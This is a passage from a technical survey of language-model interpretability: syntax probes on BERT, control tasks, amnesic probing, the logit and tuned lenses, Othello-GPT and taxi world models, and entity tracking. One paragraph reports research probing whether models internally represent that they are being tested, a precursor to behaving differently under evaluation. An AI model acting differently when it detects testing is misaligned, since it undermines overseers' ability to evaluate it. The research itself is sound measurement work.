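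Beckmann and Queloz expect mixtures like this. They argue that models often contain the higher kinds of mechanism alongside memorised fragments and shallow rules, and can use several of them in parallel. The debate about whether "language models" understand therefore looks badly posed, because the same model may answer one question with understanding and another without it. A reader who agrees with Searle, or with Bender and Koller that meaning requires an intention to communicate, can accept every finding about features and circuits and deny that any of it is understanding. That reader would be disagreeing about the word "understanding", and could still accept that a model which passes these tests works very differently from Block's table.

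## Reading grammar and early guesses from hidden layers with probes and the logit lens

By 2019, language models could usually choose "has" over "have" even when plural nouns stood between a singular subject and its verb. A model might do this with shortcuts, or it might keep track of which words belong together. To find out which, researchers trained probes for grammar on the hidden layers of Google's BERT. In 2020, a blogger found a way to turn the middle layers of GPT-2 into words without training anything. Both methods are still used, but later work has changed what people conclude from them.

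### A parse tree in BERT's vectors

Linguists draw the grammar of a sentence as a parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the word "store" comes right before "was", but the chef is out of food. The tree therefore links "was" directly to "chef", while the path from "was" to "store" has four links and runs through "chef", "ran" and "to". Anyone who knows the number of links between every pair of words can rebuild the tree by joining the pairs that are one link apart.

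Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether distances between BERT's word vectors match distances in the tree. The vectors also carry a lot of information that has nothing to do with grammar, so Hewitt and Manning looked for a matrix $B$ that keeps the relevant part and discards the rest. The squared distance between words $i$ and $j$ is then

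$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

They used one matrix for all sentences and fitted it to a collection of newspaper sentences that linguists had parsed by hand:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\,d_T(w_i,w_j)-d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\right|$$

Here $d_T$ is the number of links between two words and $|s|$ is the length of the sentence. BERT's own weights stay fixed, and its training included no parse trees.

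Suppose that $B$ turned five words of the chef sentence into these (invented) vectors:

| Word | Vector after $B$ | Squared distance from "was" | Links from "was" |
|---|---|---|---|
| was | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| chef | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| ran | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| to | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| store | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 4 |

Each link is a step of length 1 in a new direction, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. Plain distances couldn't do this for every tree. If three words depend on the same verb, each has to be 1 away from the verb and 2 away from the other two. Every pair would then have to be on opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible with three words. Real vectors fit less neatly than those in the table. Hewitt and Manning got a tree from them by joining all the words with the links that had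 the smallest total distance. They also fitted a second matrix, under which the squared length of a word's vector gives its depth in the tree, counted from the main word of the sentence.

They compared BERT with ELMo, a language model from before transformers took over, and with several baselines:

| Vectors | Links correct (%) | Main word found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9 | 2.9 |
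| ELMo's input vectors, without context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| An untrained network on top of those | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

ELMo's 17-point lead over the untrained network is the clearest evidence that training matters, because both have the same input vectors and width. BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, but letting the probe use more than 64 or 128 didn't improve the trees.

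In a blog post on the work, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt tested sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe still placed the subject and the verb close together. It mostly did so even when the verb was wrongly plural, so it wasn't just pairing singular nouns with singular verbs. Hewitt tested only a few sentences, though, and some of the probe's trees contained obvious mistakes.

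Hewitt and Manning's main score doesn't measure what kind of link joins two words, so it doesn't distinguish a verb's subject from its object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) extends their method to recover the type of each link by using the angles of the vectors as well as their distances. BERT also differs from GPT-3 in that its attention covers the words on both sides, so its vector for "chef" can include information from "was". This may matter less than expected, since *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of 147 probing studies, analysed 1,577 accuracy scores and found no significant difference between GPT-style models and others. Scores were higher for parts of speech and agreement than for hierarchical structure.

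A probe might also link words such as "chef" and "food" just because their meanings are related. To test this, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained probes on normal English and tested them on sentences such as "I povicated your briticists very much", in which invented words keep the grammar of the words they replace. They measured how well the structural probe's distances correlated with the true ones. BERT's lead over a baseline that uses only the typical tree for each sentence length shrank from 0.078 to 0.037. GPT-2, the closest of their models to GPT-3, did slightly worse than linking each word to the next (0.580 against 0.584). With a different probe, BERT stayed 20.4 percentage points ahead of vectors without context. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack grammar, because the probes had never seen nonsense words in training.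 But meaning clearly contributes to the scores on ordinary sentences.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Probes learn from thousands of labelled sentences, so a good score could reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how serious this is. Their main task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same in all sentences, so "chef" might count as an adverb throughout. No language model could have learned these labels from text. A probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's *selectivity*:

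| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on parts of speech. But the one with 1,000 hidden units could learn almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. The same kind of probe did slightly better with random labels than with real ones when predicting links in the parse tree.

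Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe labelled parts of speech a little more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), and earlier studies had also found the first layer better. But the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer may rely more on the word's identity, since that layer is closer to the input.

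*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this remedy because a control task looks nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal probe for that task simply memorises each word's label. Selectivity then depends partly on how well a probe memorises, which may have little to do with how it handles grammar. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. A complicated probe, or one that needs many examples, makes the message longer. This measures how easily a probe can extract the information, which is arguably more useful than measuring whether it can, because a powerful enough probe can extract almost anything that follows from the input.

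### Removing grammar from BERT

Neither selectivity nor description length shows whether the model uses the information. *Amnesic Probing* tested this on BERT's final layer. The procedure trains a linear probe for a property, deletes the direction the probe relies on, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicts words from the altered vectors.

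The clearest result was for the places where phrases begin. A probe could find them with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for guessing, yet deleting this information only changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.0% to 94.2%. Accuracy was this high because BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, deleting the information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, but its predictions depended little on them at this one. Across six properties, how well a probe could read a property did not correlate significantly with how much removing it affected BERT's predictions.

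Other removals sharply reduced BERT's accuracy. It fell from 94.1% to 12.3% without detailed parts of speech, and to 7.1% without the labels of dependency links, such as "subject" and "object". But removing the link labels meant deleting 738 directions from vectors with 768 dimensions, which left very little to predict from. Deleting 738 random directions instead also reduced accuracy to 12.3%.

The toy activations for singular and plural sentences show how this can happen. The best probe there used the direction (1, −1). Deleting it moves the singular activations from (3, 1) and (5, 3) to (2, 2) and (4, 4), while the plural ones stay at (1, 1) and (3, 3). A new probe still gets three of the four right, so the procedure also deletes the remaining dimension, which removes all information about sentence length. Deleting the difference between the means, (1, 0), instead moves the singular activations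 to (0, 1) and (0, 3), and the plural ones to the same two points. This removes grammatical number in one step and keeps sentence length readable.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiments with more precise methods of this kind. One of them, LEACE, comes with a proof that it removes everything a linear probe could use. It needed 41 directions for the link labels:

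| Removed from BERT | Word accuracy in *Amnesic Probing* (%) | With LEACE (%) | With as many random directions as LEACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of dependency links | 7.1 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 12.3 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Broad parts of speech | 61.9 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

BERT does use this information, since removing the link labels lowers its accuracy by about 7 points instead of 87, while random deletions do almost no harm. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back, its accuracy recovered fully. Removing information about broad parts of speech mostly affected predictions of words like "the" and "and" and did not harm predictions of nouns and verbs, as one would expect if grammar matters most for the words with the least meaning of their own.

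When removing information from a model doesn't hurt its performance, the result is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may have a second copy of the information or another way to reach the same answer.

### When to trust a probe

Researchers still use probes widely, to study things as different as moral judgements and the positions of pieces in a board game. In recent work, they mostly agree that a probe's accuracy means little by itself. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) tested a range of open-weight models and found that how well probes could extract grammar from a model did not predict at all how well the model told grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

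Researchers still use control tasks, but now design them around the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which vectors from a model's written-out reasoning would lead to the right answer if copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels only among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. When a probe has to tell two sets of texts apart, *Excess Separability* (2026) also requires comparing it with the best classifier that anyone can build from surface differences between the sets. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026)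 lists three standard checks for probes of moral content: testing on words absent from the training examples, testing on paraphrases, and swapping words so that surface cues no longer match the labels.

Even a probe that needs no training can mislead. Several groups have tested whether models represent that they are being tested by taking the mean difference between activations on prompts that announce a test and prompts that resemble ordinary use, then scoring how well this direction separates new cases. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and tried all 36 pairings with identical tasks. Across four sizes of the model Qwen2.5, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size was +0.94, −0.02 or −0.82, depending only on the wording of the ordinary prompt. Two published studies had disagreed about whether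 the score rises or falls with size, and Noël's design could reproduce both results. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. The models may well represent being tested, but a score based on a single wording can't show which model does so most strongly.

Failed probes also need careful interpretation. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) treats probe failure as a question of statistical power and derives a threshold for when a failure to find something is meaningful. Barez and colleagues recommend probes mainly as a source of hypotheses. Researchers can then test these hypotheses by copying only the part of an activation that lies along the probe's direction from one run into another and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Hewitt and Manning's original experiment included no such intervention, so it passes the decoding test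 for representation but not the other two.

### The logit lens

Probes can find only what a researcher has thought to look for and has labels for. In August 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist described an alternative in *interpreting GPT*, a post on LessWrong. The *logit lens* applies GPT-2's last step, a rescaling followed by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, to the vector after any earlier layer $\ell$ ("logits" are the token scores before the softmax):

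$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling step. The lens shows what GPT-2 would predict if the later layers added nothing.

One of the texts that nostalgebraist tried was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers. At "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top token in some middle layers was "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", a term from neuroscience. Later layers changed this to "oregressive", which is correct. At "model with 175", the top token was first "million" and later a comma, while the real text continues with "billion". To see how such a switch works, suppose that "million" scores 12 and the comma 11 halfway up. If the remaining layers add 1 to the first score and 4 to the second, the comma wins by 15 to 13. (These numbers are invented and ignore the rescaling.)

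In the post's examples, the earliest layers often gave nonsense or words that were only of the right type. By the middle layers, GPT-2's final prediction was usually among the top candidates, and the later layers mostly reordered them. This was new and useful evidence that a prediction forms gradually, but it showed little about how each layer improves the prediction.

After the first layer, the distribution was already closer to the final prediction than to the input token, so the input seemed to disappear almost at once. In one test, the prompt contained a sentence about what people mean by "plasma", followed by a second sentence that began in nearly the same way and stopped just before the word would appear again. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word showed up through the lens only in the last few layers.

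GPT-2 must have kept the information somewhere, since it could still copy the word. After readers commented, nostalgebraist added a second analysis measuring the difference from the input instead of the output. In this analysis, the jump after the first layer was much smaller. Input tokens often still ranked in the hundreds or low thousands out of about 50,000, and the first "plasma" was especially well preserved. The lens shows only what lines up with the unembedding matrix, so a token can disappear from it and still be readable in other directions.

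### Correcting the lens for each layer

The logit lens works only if the middle layers represent tokens in roughly the same way as the last one. A transformer doesn't have to do this, and if a network rotated its vectors differently at every layer, the lens would show gibberish. The residual stream makes such rotations unlikely, but the match between layers is far from perfect.

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens fails on several models newer than GPT-2. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no sensible predictions below layer 21. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the input token itself, the opposite of what nostalgebraist had seen in GPT-2. The lens also favoured some words regardless of context. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average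 word probabilities differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. The same measure gives 0.0068 bits between a model with 160 million parameters and one from the same family with 12 billion.

Their *tuned lens* adds a small correction for each layer before it applies the logit lens:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the directions that layer $\ell$ uses into those of the final layer, and the vector $b_\ell$ makes up for what the later layers add on average. Training adjusts both to bring the lens's predictions as close as possible to the model's final predictions. Training never uses the correct next word, so it does not reward the lens for learning facts about language that the model lacks. The tuned lens was less biased and more accurate than the logit lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters, about a ninth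 of GPT-3's size.

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens depends on the same information as the model. In a model with 410 million parameters, they found the directions with the most influence on the lens at layer 18 and erased each one from the model's activations. The more a direction mattered to the lens, the more its removal changed the model's output (a rank correlation of 0.89), and no direction was important to the lens but unimportant to the model.

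In another experiment, they gave models prompts whose worked examples had wrong answers. In three models, the answers that the tuned lens read from a middle layer were more accurate than the final answers, which were no better than guessing. Later layers apparently changed some right answers to wrong ones, perhaps to match the examples. This is relevant to GPT-3's odd replies to Marcus and Davis because it shows that a network can give a wrong answer even when it had information pointing to the right one.

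Because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, it can skip to the answer and hide the steps in between. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that it does this more than the logit lens. The Jacobian lens, a successor from 2026, instead estimates how a middle-layer vector affects what the model writes later.

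## A representation of the board learned from Othello moves alone

Researchers call an internal representation of the situation behind a text a *world model*. Nobody can list everything a model would have to represent to understand a newspaper article, but for a board game, a short program can compute the exact position from the moves so far. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) therefore used Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a small GPT on lists of moves and never showed it a board. If the model's activations still represented the board, the model must have computed it from the moves.

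### Legal moves from a list of squares

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. At the start, black has D4 and E5, and white has D5 and E4. If black opens on C5, the white disc on D5 is trapped and turns black. White can then reply on C4, C6 or E6. C6 is legal only because D5 is now black, but the game record so far is the single token "C5", which contains no reference to D5 or to any colour.

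Li and colleagues called their model Othello-GPT. It has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. It has about 25 million weights, roughly one seven-thousandth as many as GPT-3. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four that are occupied at the start of the game. The embeddings were initially random, so the model started with no information about which squares are neighbours. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games from a collection of about 140,000.

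On new games, the random-game model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained network. Othello has far too many possible games for a model to memorise, but Li and colleagues also tested for memorisation directly. They trained a model on 20 million games, none of which opened on C5. There are four possible opening moves, so this excluded a quarter of the possible games. The model's error rate was still only 0.02%. It could not have been repeating sequences from its training data, though it might have used some shortcut that doesn't involve a board.

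### Reading the board and editing it

To look for the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. They used linear probes and slightly more powerful ones with a hidden layer. Always answering "empty" would be wrong for about 47% of squares. These are the lowest error rates in any layer:

| Network | Linear probe (%) | Nonlinear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
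| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The nonlinear probe recovers nearly the whole board from the model trained on random games. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* cautions that such a probe might itself compute the board from the moves. The probe does much worse on the untrained network, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since training might have put the list of moves into a form the probe can use more easily without producing a board.

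Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations. They chose a target board $B'$ that differed from the real one in a single square, and changed the activation $x$ until the probe $p_\theta$ reported the target:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

$\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the probe's output fits the target board, and $\alpha$ is the size of each step. The steps work as they do in training a network, except that they adjust the activation instead of the weights. A single edit was not enough, because later layers also use information from before the edit. In one example, the next layer changed the disc back. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit at five successive layers.

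Suppose we use this method after black's opening on C5 to turn D5 back to white. On the edited board, C6 is no longer a legal reply, C4 and E6 still are, and B5, D3 and F5 become legal. No real game can reach this board, because every move has to turn at least one disc. Li and colleagues ran 1,000 tests with boards that are reachable in legal play and 1,000 with unreachable ones. For an edited board with five legal moves, for example, they took the model's top five predictions and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 for reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 for unreachable ones.

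The result for unreachable boards is more impressive, because the model can't have learned which moves to predict there from any training game. When researchers change a disc in the model's internal representation of the board, its predictions change to match the new board, so Othello-GPT passes the content test for representation as well as the decoding test.

The same edits can show which squares matter for a particular prediction. In the random-game model, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. In the championship model, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about good play.

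### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the board has no simple linear form in the model because the linear probes failed. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same random-game model and changed only the labels. They labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, instead of black or white. Linear probes then got 99.6% of squares right, compared with 75.0% using the black and white labels.

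A simplified example shows why the labels matter so much. Suppose one number in the activation is +1 if the disc on D5 belongs to the player to move, −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and 0 if the square is empty. A black disc gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, and a white disc gives the opposite. The disc's colour is therefore the product of this number and another that represents whose turn it is. A linear probe can't multiply two parts of an activation, but a probe with a hidden layer can approximate the product. About 53% of squares are empty, so a linear probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc would be right on those and half of the rest, or roughly 76% of squares. The linear probes trained on black and white labels did about this well.

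The new labels made it much simpler to edit the model's board. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for a square to the residual stream at each layer, without any gradient steps. This left an average of 0.10 errors, slightly fewer than the older method's 0.12. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc and left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without an edit.

They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had turned over, and attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. Both fit a model that works out which player owns each disc from alternating turns. This method should have trouble when a player has no legal move and must pass, because the list of moves doesn't mark passes. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) retested the model and found that its top prediction was legal in 99.94% of all positions but in 98.67% of those after a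 pass.

*How High Is 0.6?* also tested whether a probe could score well if the model had not worked out any captures. The baseline was the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score, so the model must have worked out most of the captures.

When a linear probe fails, the researcher may have chosen the wrong concept. Nanda and colleagues warn researchers against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. Othello's rules are the same for both players, so a model that only predicts legal moves can use one set of rules for "mine" and "yours" on every turn, while a person looking at the board would naturally think of black and white. Their other example is Newton's law of gravity, which uses the square of the distance between two objects. If a neuron tracked squared distance, a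 researcher looking for distance would call the representation nonlinear, although it is linear in squared distance.

### Many small rules

None of this explains how Othello-GPT works out the board. A person would replay the game one move at a time, but a transformer with 8 layers can't perform 60 updates in succession. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron, found by earlier researchers, that suggests what the model does instead. If the latest move was on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, this neuron shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, since a move on A4 may well have captured that line, but the neuron doesn't check the colours of the discs, so other neurons have to correct it when it is wrong. It also applies only to this part of the board, so the model needs separate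 neurons for similar lines elsewhere.

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. They found that short decision trees, with at most four yes-or-no questions about the board, were good predictors of the activations of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Many of these neurons detect a particular line of discs that makes a particular move legal. To test this, they switched off the neurons for one line. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that line made the move legal. Switching off the same neurons had this effect in only 8% of positions where a different line made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do what their rules predict, but other mechanisms must also contribute, because the move kept much of its probability in most positions.

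Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of this. From about the middle of the game, they could sometimes read the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the complete board. Near the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so a model can often predict them with a cruder rule. The model still used its board representation late in the game, since editing that representation reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

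Many local rules can together produce a board that is 99% correct and that determines which moves the model predicts. Critics who call such a model a "bag of heuristics", in contrast to one with a coherent world model, are therefore objecting mostly to how it computes the board. Othello-GPT seems to lack principled understanding, the third of Beckmann and Queloz's tiers, because it has learned what is really one rule many times over for different squares. Small errors also add up. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves grew during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

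### Good directions and a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that legal moves and accurate probes are too easy a standard. They give the example of a simplified Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without any information about the board.

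Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. In a version with only two columns that hold three discs each, the games "1, 2" and "2, 1" lead to the same position, so any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. A model that accepts "1, 1" after the first game but rejects it after the second is treating one position as two. The test for this error is called *compression*. The games "1" and "2" lead to different positions, but any single next move is legal after both. Separating them takes at least three moves, such as "1, 1, 1", which is legal after "2" but overfills the first column after "1". *Distinction recall* is the proportion of such separating continuations that the model accepts after the game where they are legal and rejects after the other. The random program accepts everything, so it gets a perfect score for compression and zero for distinction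 recall.

They applied both tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. Each training text contained a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one from random walks:

| Trained on | Next turn legal | Intersection read by probe | Compression | Distinction recall |
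|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first model found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. The random-walk model's share fell much less. Even so, the street map they drew from its routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. As a control, they added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to Manhattan.

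These tests don't count against the main Othello result. The Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction recall, and kept making legal moves after any number of detours. The championship version scored 0.00 and 0.27, and with 10% detours only 5% of its games were valid. In both domains, random training data produced a much better model of the world than data from sensible behaviour did. This is understandable, since data from drivers who always take the best route never includes what happens after a wrong turn.

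Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues settled the seating. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often judged a further statement possible after one set and impossible after the other, and it scored only 0.21 for compression.

### Inside the taxi model

A model can give a wrong turn because its map is wrong, or because its map is correct but it has lost track of its position. Tests of the output can't easily separate these two causes. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the 1.5-billion-weight random-walk model and concluded that its map was mostly right.

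They found a direction for each intersection by taking mean differences. At the best layer, they could recognise 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy in new rides. They then changed the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to the destination and checked whether the model's next turn led to the destination. It did in at least one case for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. To test for streets, they inserted an intersection's direction, gave the model a turn, and measured which intersection's direction grew most. The correct neighbour ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%.

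The model also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a set of directions that represent the destination's bearing. When they fixed it to a chosen bearing, the taxi followed that bearing. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. The model's ability to follow the streets is therefore separate from its ability to head toward a destination.

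Beckmann and colleagues trace the wrong turns to superposition. The model represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its residual stream, so the directions that represent them overlap. On an ordinary ride, the signal for the true position is strong enough to stand out. It weakens, and noise grows, late in a ride that is still far from its destination, because training almost never included that situation. A wrong intersection can then become the most active one, and the model makes a turn that would be legal at that intersection. Removing the noise or strengthening the true position removed much of the probability of illegal turns.

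This also changes how to interpret the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues checked, the model represented both routes as ending at the same, correct intersection. Yet 94 of the pairs failed the test, because the continuations led to long rides of the kind on which the model gets lost. When the researchers moved the destinations further away but kept the first parts of the routes the same, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

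This answer is convincing for the random-walk model, but that was the best of the three. The models trained on shortest routes also failed the distinction test and broke down after a few detours, so their maps may really be poor. Vafa and colleagues' practical warning still holds, because a correct map inside the model doesn't help a passenger who ends up on the wrong street. Better training may help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) changed the training objective so that a model must also predict its own next internal state, which produced more accurate and compact maps from the same taxi data.

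### Using a world model for something new

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can apply what it has learned to a new task. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions almost perfectly, then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if the model had learned Newton's mechanics, because the force follows from the masses and the distance, but the model predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers fitted formulas to its predictions for five samples of solar systems, they got a different law for each sample, and none matched Newton's.

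For Othello, they gave random labels to boards, trained models on a few labelled games, and checked how the models labelled other games. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to two games that end in the same position. A transformer that had already learned Othello did this no more often than an untrained one (0.703 against 0.708), and it was worse at distinguishing different boards (0.624 against 0.843). It tended to group boards with the same legal next moves. Similarly, Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model represents intersections with the same legal turns with similar directions.

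These results are compatible with the successful edits, which tested something different. The edits show that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board to predict legal moves. Further training changes the weights, and with few examples it will make a model rely on whatever information is easiest to reuse, which for these models seems to be the list of legal moves. So a model's representation of the board may not be available for every purpose, the way a person's knowledge of the board would be.

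### From games to language

Larger networks can also learn the Othello board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy. Results from models trained on ordinary text are more relevant to GPT-3. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) used linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (2026) found information about chess positions in Qwen and Mistral models that had no special training on chess. Both results come from probes, so they pass only the decoding test.

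Cities don't move, so a model can store their locations as facts. A story in which objects change places is a closer parallel to Othello. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that sufficiently large models track the objects in such stories more accurately than people do. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how language models do this. Each of their texts describes objects in seven boxes, gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with "Box 1 contains the".

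If the model kept a running inventory, as Othello-GPT keeps a board, a probe on the last token should be able to find every object's box. In CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, such probes were right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text, where guessing gives about 12%. Probes that only tested whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The model apparently collects the relevant objects from the earlier text all at once, after the text names a box. It did not go through the instructions one by one in successive layers.

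This shortcut can cause mistakes. To handle "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model marks the jar with a tag that suppresses it as an answer, but the tag isn't tied to Box 2. Tang and colleagues used this to predict new kinds of mistakes, which the models then made. They partly fixed these mistakes by cancelling the tag.

Tang and colleagues suspect that the models keep no inventory because the text names each object, which lets them look it up later. Othello-GPT can't do this, since its input never names the discs that a move captures. It also has to predict legal moves after every token, which depends on most of the board each time, whereas a text about boxes seldom requires the contents of all seven at once. The Othello result shows that predicting the next token can produce a world model that the network uses, but it gives little reason to expect a complete and constantly updated one in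 GPT-3. A researcher who probed only for the full inventory could have concluded that the model wasn't tracking the boxes at all, just as probing only for black and white discs could have been misleading in Othello.

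## How attention heads copy patterns and pick out names in a prompt

GPT-3 became known for learning tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Its weights don't change during this process, so whatever it learns from the examples must be in its activations. Only attention heads move information between token positions, so researchers focused on them. They found some heads that continue repeated sequences and others that carry a kind of summary of the task. They also traced how GPT-2 predicts the right name at the end of a sentence.

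### Induction heads

Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. "Dursley" is now a good guess for the next word. More generally, after a sequence A B ... A, it is often worth predicting B. One attention head on its own can't normally do this. It would have to find B by the token that came before it, and B's embedding contains no information about its neighbours. Two heads in different layers can do it together:

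1. At B, a *previous-token head* attends to the position just before and adds to B's residual stream the information that A came before.
2. At the second A, an *induction head* in a later layer compares the current token with these marks. The mark at B matches, so the head puts most of its attention there.
3. The induction head copies B into the residual stream at the second A, which raises B's score as the next token.

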